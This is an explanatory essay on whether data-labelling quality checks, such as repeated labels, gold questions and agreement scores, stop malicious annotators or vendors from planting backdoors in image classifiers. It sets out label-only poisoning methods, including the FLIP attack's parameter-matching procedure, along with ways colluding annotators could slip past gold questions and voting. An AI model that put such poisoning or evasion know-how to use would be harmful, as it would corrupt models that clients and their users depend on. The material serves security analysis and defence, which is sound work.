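# Malicious annotators and labelling vendors: how far quality checks stop them planting backdoors

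## How labels are bought and what a backdoor needs

Data labelling means giving each item in a training set the answer a model should learn to produce for it, such as the word "truck" for a photograph of a truck or a score for a chatbot's reply. Training treats these labels as correct. Developers rarely do all the labelling themselves. They buy labels from anonymous people on the internet, outsourcing firms and, increasingly, contractors with professional expertise. Annotators are the people paid to assign labels, and the client is the organisation that orders the labels and trains a model on them.

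Clients use standard checks to catch mistakes in the labels they buy. One is redundancy, in which several annotators label the same item and the client combines their answers. Clients also mix in gold questions, items whose correct answer they already know, to test the annotators. And they compute agreement scores, which measure how often an annotator's labels match those of others on the same items. These checks were developed to deal with tired, hurried and dishonest workers. It is much less clear that they would stop someone who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a signal chosen by the attacker. Much depends on who handles a label before it reaches the client.

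### Three ways of buying labels

On an open crowdsourcing platform, many strangers do small tasks for small payments. The best-known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and reportedly had more than 500,000 workers at its peak, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Its workers labelled ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images used to develop much of modern computer vision. Amazon shut the platform down on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), but its documentation still describes well how such a market runs.

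Suppose a client on Amazon Mechanical Turk wanted labels for 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and one photograph showed a truck. The client chose the photograph, posted it as a task, set the price and decided how many workers could answer it. A worker browsing the marketplace accepted the task, looked at the photograph and picked "truck" from the list. Other workers could answer the same photograph, each under a separate assignment. The client then retrieved every submitted answer, as *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, explains.

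Clients were responsible for checking the work they bought on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to the platform's help pages, Amazon did not decide which work to approve, and answers that a client left unreviewed for 30 days were approved automatically. Clients could sort answers by worker ID to see which account had given each label, though one person may hold several accounts. They could also leave it to software to combine the answers. Ground Truth, AWS's labelling service, by default sent each image to three workers and merged their answers into a single label, using a statistical method that estimates how reliable each worker is, according to AWS's *Annotation consolidation*.

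A managed vendor sells finished labels. It recruits the annotators, manages them and checks their work, and the client deals with the firm. iMerit, for example, advertises 5,500 labellers in the United States and India on its *AWS Sagemaker ground truth* page. If the truck photograph goes to a vendor, the client still picks it, but the vendor decides which employee sees it, how many employees label it and who reviews the result. The client receives one answer that the firm vouches for, and may never learn who labelled the photograph.

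In practice, clients differ in how much they see of a vendor's annotators. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Kenyan woman who worked night shifts for Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied annotators to Meta. She and her colleagues worked inside Meta's own software, and Sama added little beyond a time clock. Meta also controlled the flow of items. When a Swedish newspaper reported in February 2026 on the intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses captured, Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the same day. A client can therefore watch a vendor's staff closely, but many see far less because the work reaches annotators through layers of subcontractors. Arends cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, with at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and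 Nvidia between them.

For language models, developers have moved towards expert contractors, whom specialised firms recruit and vet. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies; Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. Each item to be labelled is a conversation, which OpenAI supplies after a filter has tried to remove personal details such as names and addresses. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractor reads the conversation and a summary of the user's earlier ChatGPT use, writes down what the user was trying to accomplish, then critiques several versions of the reply in writing and rates them from one to seven. In other such jobs, the contractor writes the prompt or the answer that the model is to imitate.

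The checkers are often contractors as well. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents from OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One document instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a colleague's work and not to reveal what made them suspicious. A rating from one to seven is also harder to check than a label such as "truck", because two competent people can honestly disagree about the rating.

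### What a backdoor is

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) illustrates a backdoor with a model that sorts photographs into ten classes, including trucks and deer. The model classifies ordinary photographs well, but when an attacker lays a particular pattern, called the trigger, over a photograph of a truck, the model outputs "deer". Trucks are the source class, the true class of the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and deer are the target class, the class the model outputs for those inputs.

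The pattern can be very faint. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the truck-to-deer attack with a ripple that changes 951 of each image's 1,024 pixels, none by more than 6 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

To measure how well a backdoor works, researchers apply the trigger to test images of the source class and count how many the model assigns to the target class. In symbols,

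$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in S : f(T(x)) = t\}|}{|S|},$$

where $S$ is the set of source-class test images (1,000 trucks in this case), $T$ adds the trigger, $f$ is the trained model, $t$ is the target class and the upright bars give the number of images in a set. The figure needs a baseline, because honest models make mistakes too. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on correct labels reads 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A success rate of 6% would therefore mean a working (if feeble) backdoor in the first case and nothing at all in the second.

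The attacker needs a high success rate on images with the trigger, but the model must also stay accurate on images without it. Otherwise the client will notice a problem in ordinary testing and may reject the model.

A backdoor attacker usually stamps a trigger onto some training images and gives those images the target label, so that the model learns to associate the two. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) argued that the labels would look blatantly wrong to anyone who checked these examples. An annotator faces a more basic obstacle, because the images belong to the client. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that many companies therefore considered outsourced labelling safe. They reasoned that if nobody outside the company could put a trigger into the training images, the model should have no trigger to learn.

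In a label-only attack, the attacker changes labels but not images, and may be able to plant a backdoor using patterns that the images already contain. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of weather. If every training photograph taken on a cloudy day is labelled as the target class, the model may learn to associate clouds with that class. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor with a photograph that happens to be cloudy, or with a slightly edited sunny one.

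### What an annotator controls

An annotator controls the labels on the items he handles, and on an open platform he has some choice of which tasks to accept. If the job involves writing, he also controls the text and can put a trigger phrase into the training data himself, which brings him much closer to the classic attacker. He normally cannot alter the client's images, add new ones, choose the model or interfere with the training run. To activate the backdoor, someone must also give the deployed model an input containing the trigger, and labelling work doesn't provide a way to do that.

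An annotator also does not choose which items he receives, and the published attacks assume much more knowledge and control than most annotators have. In Dey and Islam's experiments, the attacker can train models on the client's images, scores all 50,000 of them and changes the 1,500 labels that will do the most damage. Jha and colleagues first assume that the attacker knows the training images and the design of the client's model, then relax both assumptions. A real annotator sees only his share of the items, and under redundancy other people label those items too. Both experiments start with the wrong labels already in the training set, so they are good evidence of what such labels do there but don't test how easily an annotator could get them in.

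A lone annotator can pass the entry tests and work on a project for months, but he gives only one answer per item. A colluding group, which may be several annotators or one person with several accounts, can coordinate its answers. Collecting several answers per item works best when annotators make mistakes independently, and a colluding group can prevent this. If two of an item's three answers come from the group, it wins a simple majority vote. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) lists the absence of collusion among the qualities of a good crowd, but a client cannot simply look it up in a worker's profile. Jha and colleagues motivate their work by asserting that colluding annotators could easily mislabel a dataset unnoticed because honest labels are so noisy, but their attack does not have to get past a platform's checks.

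The vendor as a whole is in a much stronger position than either, because it can set every answer on an item and also runs the checks. Matching labels from three of its employees give the client little protection if the vendor, or someone with access to the finished file, wants the label to be wrong.

### Carelessness, cheating and sabotage

Most bad labels come from carelessness or cheating rather than attacks. Careless annotators misread the instructions or click without looking, with no particular result in mind. Cheats want to be paid without doing the work. On Mechanical Turk, where a task typically paid a few cents, workers earned more by working faster, and the modern way to do that is to let a language model do the task. TechRadar mentions a Swiss study from 2023 in which 46% of the workers surveyed had relied on AI systems. Expert contractors do it too, and one told Cox that people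 lose their jobs over it "all the time".

Sabotage is different because the saboteur wants the model to come out worse. Another contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose, and at other times paying no attention and choosing at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, with hundreds of other people rating as well. This single anonymous account shows that the motive exists among people who do this work, but it is little evidence of whether acting on it succeeds.

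A backdoor needs a model that works well except when the trigger appears, so the attacker has every reason to label nearly all items correctly and mislabel only the few that teach the model the backdoor. An annotator who instead picks the worst answer every time makes the model generally worse and leaves a conspicuous record.

The common checks are much better at catching the first two kinds of bad work than sabotage. Daniel and colleagues describe a study that treated workers as cheats if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time. With ten classes, a person clicking at random would disagree about 90% of the time and be caught. An annotator who deliberately mislabels three photographs in a hundred would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's reviewers look for signs of cheating such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, but a saboteur who works slowly and in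 his own words would show neither. Daniel and colleagues judged the platforms of 2018 and earlier to be poorly defended even against ordinary cheating, though a client could add its own checks.

People who take the quality-control view expect several honest answers to outvote a bad one, and test questions to identify anyone who is often wrong. They expect the few wrong labels that remain to reduce the model's accuracy slightly and do no other harm.

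People who take the security view start from experiments like that of Jha and colleagues, who changed 2% of the labels in a standard image set and got a model that gave the attacker's answer on 99.4% of test images containing the trigger. They add that a patient group of annotators, or a vendor, could deliver those labels and keep a good record, because the usual checks measure how often an annotator is wrong but rarely which items the errors fall on.

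## The case that repeated labels and test questions contain bad workers

Crowdsourcing researchers treat bad labels as an estimation problem. Every photograph has a true class, every annotator reports it with some error, and the client has to work out the true class from several unreliable reports. On this view the client doesn't need to know why an annotator is wrong. A tired worker, a cheat and a saboteur all give answers that conflict with other people's, so the client can measure how often each one disagrees and give the worst ones less weight. Daniel and colleagues cite research showing that malicious workers easily do harm if suitable quality controls are missing. People who take the quality-control view infer that suitable controls can contain the harm.

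### Outvoting a wrong answer

Suppose $k$ annotators answer the same yes-or-no question, where $k$ is odd. Each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is wrong whenever fewer than half of them are right, so

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{i=0}^{(k-1)/2} \binom{k}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{k-i}.$$

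With three annotators there are two ways for this to happen. All three can err, with probability $(1-p)^3$, or exactly two can, with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. For annotators who are right nine times in ten, that gives 0.001 + 0.027, or 2.8%. The same sum for other cases gives these error rates:

| Accuracy of each annotator | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
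| 80% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

If annotators are 90% accurate, assigning one to each of 50,000 items would leave 5,000 wrong labels. A majority vote of three annotators per item would leave 1,400, and a vote of five about 430. Voting helps much less when annotators are right only slightly more than half the time, and it adds errors when they are right less than half the time.

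Wrong labels win the vote less often when a task has ten classes, because two people who are both wrong will often pick different wrong classes. Suppose three annotators each have 90% accuracy and their mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong classes. At least two of them would agree on a wrong class for only about 165 of the 50,000 photographs. All three would give different answers for about another 1,235, which the client could send out again.

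By the same arithmetic, a lone saboteur would rarely succeed. If he labels a truck as a deer, he wins the vote only when one of his two honest colleagues makes the same mistake, which has a probability of about 2.2%. Jha and colleagues needed wrong labels on 1,000 images, or 2% of a 50,000-image set, for their backdoor. To get that many through, he would have to mislabel about 45,000 photographs. Real mistakes are more common between classes that people confuse, such as dogs and cats, so he would do better with those. A partner who labels the same photographs would help him far more.

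A client could spend the money for repeated labels on labelling more photographs instead. A budget of 30,000 labels covers 30,000 photographs once each, with a tenth of them labelled wrongly, or 10,000 photographs three times each, with fewer than 3% labelled wrongly. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) report in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied this trade-off and found in extensive experiments that repeated labelling can give a considerable advantage.

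Repeated labelling is especially worthwhile when the client buys extra labels only where they are needed. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff tested this in *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, using a simulated task where workers judged how relevant a document was to a search query. They began with five votes per document and added up to three more wherever two methods of combining the votes gave different answers. Accuracy rose by 3.5% with only 4% more votes.

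### Weighting annotators by their record

A simple majority counts everyone equally. If the client knew how often each annotator was wrong on yes-or-no questions, it could do better by giving each vote the weight

$$w = \ln \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is that annotator's error rate. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, give this as the optimal rule when errors are independent and equally likely on every item. An annotator who is right nine times in ten gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right six times in ten gets 0.4, so the first outvotes five of the second kind. Someone who tosses a coin gets zero. An annotator who is right only once in ten gets −2.2, which means that the client should take his "yes" as good evidence for "no".

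The client doesn't know these error rates, but it can estimate them from the answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, using the grades that five anaesthetists had each given 45 patients on a four-point scale, with no answer key. Their model gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often he gives each possible answer for each true class, which shows patterns that a single accuracy figure would hide. According to the table that Vuurens and colleagues reproduce for one anaesthetist, he graded about 90% of the true grade 1 patients correctly but called the grade 4 patients "3" more often than "4", and he was never more than one grade out.

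The method starts with a guess at the true labels, and a majority vote will do. It then alternates between two calculations. First it treats the current guesses as the truth and fills in each annotator's confusion matrix by counting. If $T_{ia}$ is the current probability that item $i$ belongs to class $a$, then the chance that annotator $j$ answers $b$ when the truth is $a$ is

$$\pi^{(j)}_{ab} = \frac{\text{sum of } T_{ia} \text{ over the items that } j \text{ labelled } b}{\text{sum of } T_{ia} \text{ over all the items that } j \text{ labelled}}.$$

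Next it uses the matrices to revise the guesses. It multiplies together the chances of all the answers that an item received, once for each class the item might belong to:

$$T_{ia} \propto P_a \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{a,\,\ell_{ij}},$$

where $P_a$ is the estimated share of class $a$ in the whole set and $\ell_{ij}$ is the answer that annotator $j$ gave. The client repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing.

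In a small example with a saboteur who is always wrong, four annotators label six photographs. A, B and C make one mistake each, while X recognises every photograph and deliberately gives the opposite answer.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | truck | truck | truck | deer | deer | deer |
| A | truck | truck | truck | deer | deer | truck |
| B | truck | truck | deer | deer | deer | deer |
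| C | truck | deer | truck | deer | deer | deer |
| X | deer | deer | deer | truck | truck | truck |
| Majority | truck | tie | tie | deer | deer | tie |

X's answers have left half the votes tied. The method first counts each tie as half a truck and half a deer. In the first round of matrices, X is estimated to call 80% of trucks "deer" and 71% of deer "truck". With those matrices, photographs 2 and 3 have a 90% probability of being trucks and photograph 6 has a 91% probability of being a deer, so all three ties are resolved correctly. In the next round, the estimates for X rise to 97% and 93%. The client could have discarded X's answers and settled the three ties by two votes to one, but reversing them makes the margin three to one.

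An annotator like X is therefore more useful to the client than someone who clicks at random. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, built a method around this point. An expert labels a small random sample, and each annotator gets a score from his results on it:

$$\alpha = (p - q)(1 - E),$$

where $p$ is the share he got right, $q$ is the share he got wrong and $E$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when $p$ is one half. A 90% accurate annotator scores about 0.42, a random one scores zero and one who is 90% wrong scores about −0.42. The method then flips the answers of anyone with a negative score and gives them as much weight as a good annotator's.

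But weighted voting isn't always better than a simple majority. In simulations by Vuurens and colleagues, the two were almost equal when every worker was competent (83.7% accuracy for Dawid and Skene's weighted method, 84% for the majority). With a mixed population, the weighted method did better until about 60% of the workers were spammers (this literature's term for cheats), after which the simple majority did better.

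### A guarantee for weighted voting

Dawid and Skene's procedure can go wrong if its first guess is poor, and it came without a proof of how accurate the final labels would be. Karger and colleagues supplied a proof for a related method. In their model the client has a large number of yes-or-no questions, sends each one to $\ell$ annotators and gives each annotator $r$ questions, with the pairing left to chance. Annotator $j$ answers every question correctly with the same probability $p_j$, independently of everyone else. One number describes the quality of the crowd:

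$$q = \text{average of } (2p_j - 1)^2.$$

A perfect annotator contributes 1 to this average and a coin-tosser contributes 0. One who is always wrong also contributes 1, for the reason that X turned out to be useful. The method repeatedly weighs each answer by how well that annotator's other answers fit the emerging consensus. Given enough questions, and enough answers from each annotator, the expected share of wrong final labels is at most

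$$2e^{-\ell q/32}.$$

The error bound shrinks exponentially as the client buys more labels per question. Karger and colleagues also proved that no method can do better across all crowds of a given quality, apart from the constant in the exponent. For example, if a share $q$ of the annotators is always right and everyone else guesses, a question with $\ell$ labels goes only to guessers with probability $(1-q)^\ell$. Even a client who knew who was guessing would then have only a 50% chance of choosing the right label. With $q = 0.3$ and five labels per question, this alone makes 8.4% of the final labels wrong. A simple majority vote is much less efficient in poor crowds. In the worst case, the number of labels it needs grows with $1/q^2$, compared with $1/q$ for the weighted method.

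The constant of 32 is too cautious for deciding how many labels to buy. A client who followed the bound with a crowd of quality 0.3 would buy about 565 labels per question to get the error below 1%. The method did much better than that in practice. In a simulation with 1,000 questions and a crowd of that quality, it overtook majority voting at five labels per question. In a test on Mechanical Turk, where 28 workers compared colours, it did so at around eight.

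The method does worse than a simple majority when $(\ell-1)(r-1)q^2 < 1$, because it has too few answers to tell good annotators from bad ones. A client can get above this threshold by giving each annotator more questions, without buying more labels for each question.

The guarantee also requires the average annotator to be right more than half the time. Without that assumption, you can't tell from the labels whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong, because the same labels would fit the opposite set of true answers equally well.

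### Test questions with known answers

Gold questions check each annotator against an answer key rather than against other annotators' labels. The client can therefore reject anyone who gets too many wrong, even if every other annotator is colluding.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions a client uses should be the square root of the number of labels an annotator gives. The rule comes from earlier research on estimation tasks such as guessing prices. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20 gold questions, and someone who labels 10,000 would get 100. Other designs test workers much more often. In one that the paper describes, workers saw one gold question for every four questions, got a warning when their accuracy was too low and lost access to the task if they didn't improve.

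The client also needs many gold questions, because annotators notice and flag repeated ones. Writing the questions by hand is expensive, so some clients generate them with software.

A pass mark on gold questions can let bad workers through and reject honest ones. Vuurens and colleagues simulated a rule in which 30% of the questions were gold and an annotator had to get half of them right. With ten gold questions, each with five possible answers, a person who clicks at random would pass only about 3% of the time. But an honest annotator who is right 65% of the time, the average for honest workers in their simulations, would fail about 9% of the time. More gold questions would reduce both errors but cost more. Vuurens and colleagues also found three workers on Mechanical Turk who seemed to answer some questions properly and spam the rest, with an average accuracy of 52%. A worker like that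 would pass the ten-question test about two times in three.

Gold questions can also improve honest annotators' work if the client tells them how they did. Hettiachchi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around faces and tested five common ways to improve quality, including bonuses, higher pay for harder images and splitting the task into smaller pieces. Only gold questions with feedback improved quality. The best version, which added warnings and bonuses, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than with no gold questions. But feedback that reveals which questions were tests also shows annotators what the tests look like.

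### Agreement scores

Agreement scores cost less than gold questions, since the client computes them from labels it already has. The simplest is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer, but this flatters them when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

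A client with many annotators usually wants a single score for each of them, and it can get one by checking how often each person's labels match the majority of the others'. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, did this when they paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers on every post. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. Even so, only 74.6% and 71.0% of the labels in the first two production batches matched the majority, below the 79.8% they expected from earlier tests. A few prolific workers had been labelling posts without reading them.

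To find such workers, Rizoiu and colleagues calculated a majority agreement proportion for each one:

$$\text{MAP}_j = \frac{\text{posts where } j \text{ gave the majority label of the other workers}}{\text{posts that } j \text{ labelled}}.$$

They flagged anyone who scored below 0.25 as malicious and had other people redo the work. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%. For later batches, they admitted only workers who had already labelled at least 20 posts and scored at least 0.5. Finally, they discarded every post on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. This strongly supports the quality-control view, because a handful of people had done most of the damage and could be identified with a simple score.

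The cut-offs were lenient. With three possible answers, a worker clicking at random would match the majority about a third of the time, so he would normally pass the 0.25 cut-off and be stopped only by the later one of 0.5. A worker who always clicked "neither" would pass both, since 77.9% of the posts in the final dataset carried that label, but his kappa against the majority would be zero. Two workers who used the three labels in the same proportions as the final dataset would agree on 64% of posts by chance, so if they actually agreed on 80%, their kappa would be only 0.44.

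Clients can make the score more informative by measuring the size of an annotator's mistakes. On a five-point scale, honest people who disagree with the consensus usually land one point away, while random clickers often land three or four points away. Vuurens and colleagues scored workers by the average squared distance of their answers from the consensus, and added a second score for suspiciously repetitive answers. They tried both scores on 33 real workers and rejected 13. The rejected workers' answers matched the consensus 31% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the 20 they kept. This is encouraging, but the consensus came from the workers themselves, so the test couldn't have revealed a mistake that most of them shared.

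### Annotators who coordinate

Most of these methods assume that bad annotators act alone, and they can fail suddenly as bad annotators become more numerous. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi simulated labels for a standard dataset of 3,196 chess positions and tested five methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's. The accuracy of all five fell steeply once the share of bad labellers grew too high. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked what a client can still prove when the bad annotators may do anything, including conspire.

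One approach uses the fact that conspirators agree with each other too often. Take two annotators with error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ on yes-or-no questions. Kleindessner and Awasthi start from the formula

$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2 + 2\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + 2c,$$

where $c$ is the covariance of their errors, which measures how far the two tend to be wrong on the same items. If both err on 10% of items and do so independently, $c$ is zero and they agree 82% of the time. If they deliberately err on the same 10%, they agree every time. Kleindessner and Awasthi proved that a client can use such rates to recover everyone's error rate even when almost half the annotators collude perfectly. The rest, at least two more than half of the total, must make independent errors, with the same error rate on every item, and be right more often than not.

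The client needs no gold questions for this, but each pair of annotators must label many of the same items. For 20 annotators, the bound that Kleindessner and Awasthi use guarantees an estimate of each pair's agreement rate to within about 2 percentage points (with 95% confidence) only if the pair has labelled about 10,000 of the same items.

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, also assume an honest majority and use no labels from the client. When annotators disagree on a yes-or-no item, those who said yes share one penalty point and those who said no share another. If four say yes and one says no, the four get a quarter of a point each and the dissenter gets a whole point. The method treats annotators with high average penalties as suspects. On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspects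 made the final labels 9.8% more accurate on average, across six methods of combining answers.

Conspirators can turn this scheme against honest annotators. If three conspirators outvote two honest annotators, each conspirator gets a third of a penalty point and each honest annotator gets half. Jagabathula and colleagues therefore designed a harsher version, which gives each whole point to a single annotator and spreads the points as evenly as possible across all annotators. They proved a limit on how many items even all-knowing conspirators can corrupt under this version, provided that each honest annotator either is always right or guesses at random.

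They also proved, however, that $k$ conspirators can make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest annotators. On the items where this works, no method that uses only the answers can do better than a random guess. The number of such items depends on which honest annotators labelled which items. The harsher scheme comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, but the client may still lose some labels.

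*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) drops the assumption that most raters are honest. People rate the quality of many items, and the client wants to pick out the best ones. Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters need be reliable, and this may be less than half. The others may collude and may know exactly how the honest raters behave. The client looks for large groups of raters who rank the items in roughly the same way. The honest raters form one such group, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. The client then rates a few random items itself and trusts the group whose ratings best match its own.

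The client needs its own ratings when honest raters are in the minority. Without them, conspirators could copy the honest group's whole pattern of ratings but shuffle which items the ratings apply to, and the client could not tell which group was honest.

How much must the client rate? If $\beta$ is the fraction of items the client wants to select and $\varepsilon$ is the loss in average quality it will accept, then with at least 99% probability it succeeds if the number of ratings from each rater, $k$, and from the client itself, $k_0$, are at least of the order of

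$$k \sim \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \sim \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

When there are as many raters as items, neither number grows with the size of the dataset. A client with ten million items would not have to rate more of them itself than a client with ten thousand.

A client could apply this to labelling by treating each photograph and its proposed label as an item, and asking raters whether the label is right. Suppose half the raters are honest and nine labels in ten are right. If the client accepts a loss of 10%, it would have to make about 340 ratings itself, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. But a loss of 10% leaves ample room for a backdoor that needs 2% of the labels. Reducing the loss to 2% would take about 13,000 of the client's own ratings by the same formula, and each of the other raters would have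 to do 625 times as much work. The theorem shows that a client can defeat a dishonest majority in principle, but the work required looks prohibitive at the precision that matters for backdoors.

### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that annotators make errors independently, or at least that the honest ones do. Steinhardt and colleagues allow dishonest raters to coordinate in any way, but still assume that honest raters err independently. Honest people often make the same mistake because of an ambiguous instruction or a blurry photograph. On such items, a majority vote of five offers much less protection than the 0.9% in the table suggests, and a saboteur who targets them will have honest annotators choosing the same wrong label.

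Karger and colleagues also assume that an annotator is equally likely to be wrong on every item. Dawid and Skene's model allows an annotator to be worse at trucks than at deer, but it still treats all trucks alike. Kleindessner and Awasthi point out that this assumption rules out collusion, except by people who are always wrong. Real workers break the assumption without meaning harm. Jagabathula and colleagues mention workers who answer the first few questions properly and the rest at random, and others who give one fixed answer to certain kinds of item. A backdoor attacker who mislabels only a few chosen trucks would break it on purpose, and his confusion matrix would show only his average error rate across all trucks.

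Gold questions work only if annotators cannot tell them from ordinary items. Vuurens and colleagues note that spammers know about gold questions and may answer properly when a question looks easy and unambiguous, as gold questions tend to be. Clients make this worse by choosing items whose answers are beyond dispute. The gold questions must also cover the items that an attacker cares about. If he mislabels only trucks photographed under a cloudy sky, a gold set of sunlit trucks will never catch him. If the client draws gold questions at random from the whole collection, and one truck in fifty has a cloudy sky, only about one gold truck in fifty will test for the attack.

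## The case that wrong labels alone can plant a backdoor

Security researchers object that an attacker who chooses his wrong labels carefully may need fewer than quality checks already miss. A majority vote of three annotators who are each 90% accurate still leaves 1,400 wrong answers on 50,000 yes-or-no questions. The best-known label-only attack needs 1,000 wrong labels on 50,000 photographs, and sometimes 300 are enough.

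### Why clean images seemed safe

According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, for years every backdoor attack on image classifiers involved altered images, even as attackers had less and less freedom. In the first attacks, the attacker ran the whole training process and stamped a visible pattern onto some of the images. Later attackers could only supply training data, so they made the trigger too faint for a person to see. Others then altered only the images and left every label correct. A client who took its own photographs and bought only the labels seemed safe from backdoors.

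Some definitions still make this assumption. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a poisoned training set as one with extra examples inserted, each consisting of an image with the trigger applied and a label that may be right or wrong.

An experiment by Jha and colleagues shows why the belief was reasonable. They gave a model a conventional backdoor that worked on 99.8% of triggered images, used it to label clean images and trained a second model on those labels. In the second model, the trigger worked only 0.2% of the time. Because the clean images didn't contain the trigger, the first model presumably labelled them much as a model without a backdoor would, so its labels carried no trace of the backdoor.

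Researchers already knew that wrong labels could make a model misclassify ordinary images, but they doubted that wrong labels could also teach it to respond to a pattern that nobody had added to the training images.

### A combination of objects as the trigger

Kangjie Chen and colleagues got around the problem in 2023 by using a trigger that the images already contained. They attacked multi-label models, which list the objects in a photograph. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in the same scene. The attacker finds the training images that contain all three and falsifies their labels. Depending on the false labels, the model learns to miss an object that is there, report one that isn't or mistake one for another when the combination appears.

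This attack requires no mathematics. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, re-tested it on two standard photo collections with 5% of the labels changed, and it succeeded 87.5% and 85.2% of the time. But the model's average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it finds objects, fell to about 74 for the class under attack, compared with about 93 under a subtler attack that Xu and colleagues designed. A client who checked the model's results class by class would have good reason to investigate.

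*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is hardly a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker can't add the trigger to an arbitrary photograph. He has to wait for a scene that contains the right objects, or arrange one.

The method also works poorly when each photograph gets a single label. A picture labelled "truck" has no list of objects to combine, so the attacker can only pick trucks at random and label them deer. Jha and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 1,000 random trucks relabelled, the model classified 16.2% of triggered trucks as deer. With 5,000 relabelled, the figure was 94.9%, but the training set has only 5,000 trucks, so the model had probably just learned to call trucks deer, with or without the trigger. Its accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points, about what you'd expect if it got one class in ten wrong.

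### Labels that imitate a backdoored model

Jha and colleagues designed an attack called FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison") to work for a trigger chosen in advance, on photographs with one label each.

FLIP starts from a model that already has the backdoor and looks for labels that would make another model develop in the same way. In principle, an attacker could find the labels that give the best backdoor by training a model on every possible set of wrong labels, but there are far too many sets to try.

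A model learns by slightly changing its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, after each batch of images and labels. The batch affects the model only through these changes. If a batch of clean images with a few wrong labels changes the parameters in the same way as a batch of triggered images, it produces the same model, even though none of its images contain the trigger.

In the first stage, the attacker trains a backdoored model of his own, which Jha and colleagues call the expert. He takes the client's dataset, adds copies of the truck images with the trigger applied and the label "deer", and trains on the result. The client never sees this model. The attacker needs it only for a record of its parameters at many points during training.

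The second stage looks for labels that reproduce those changes. The attacker picks a recorded point, where the parameters are $\theta_k$, and takes one training step in two different ways. The first step uses the batch that the expert learned from, triggered images included, and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The second uses the same batch with the triggered images swapped for their clean originals and with labels that the attacker can adjust, and it leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The mismatch between the two is

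$$L = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2},$$

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of parameters. If the two steps end at the same point, $L$ is 0. If the second step leaves the parameters where they were, $L$ is 1. The attacker adjusts the labels to make $L$ smaller, then repeats this from other recorded points.

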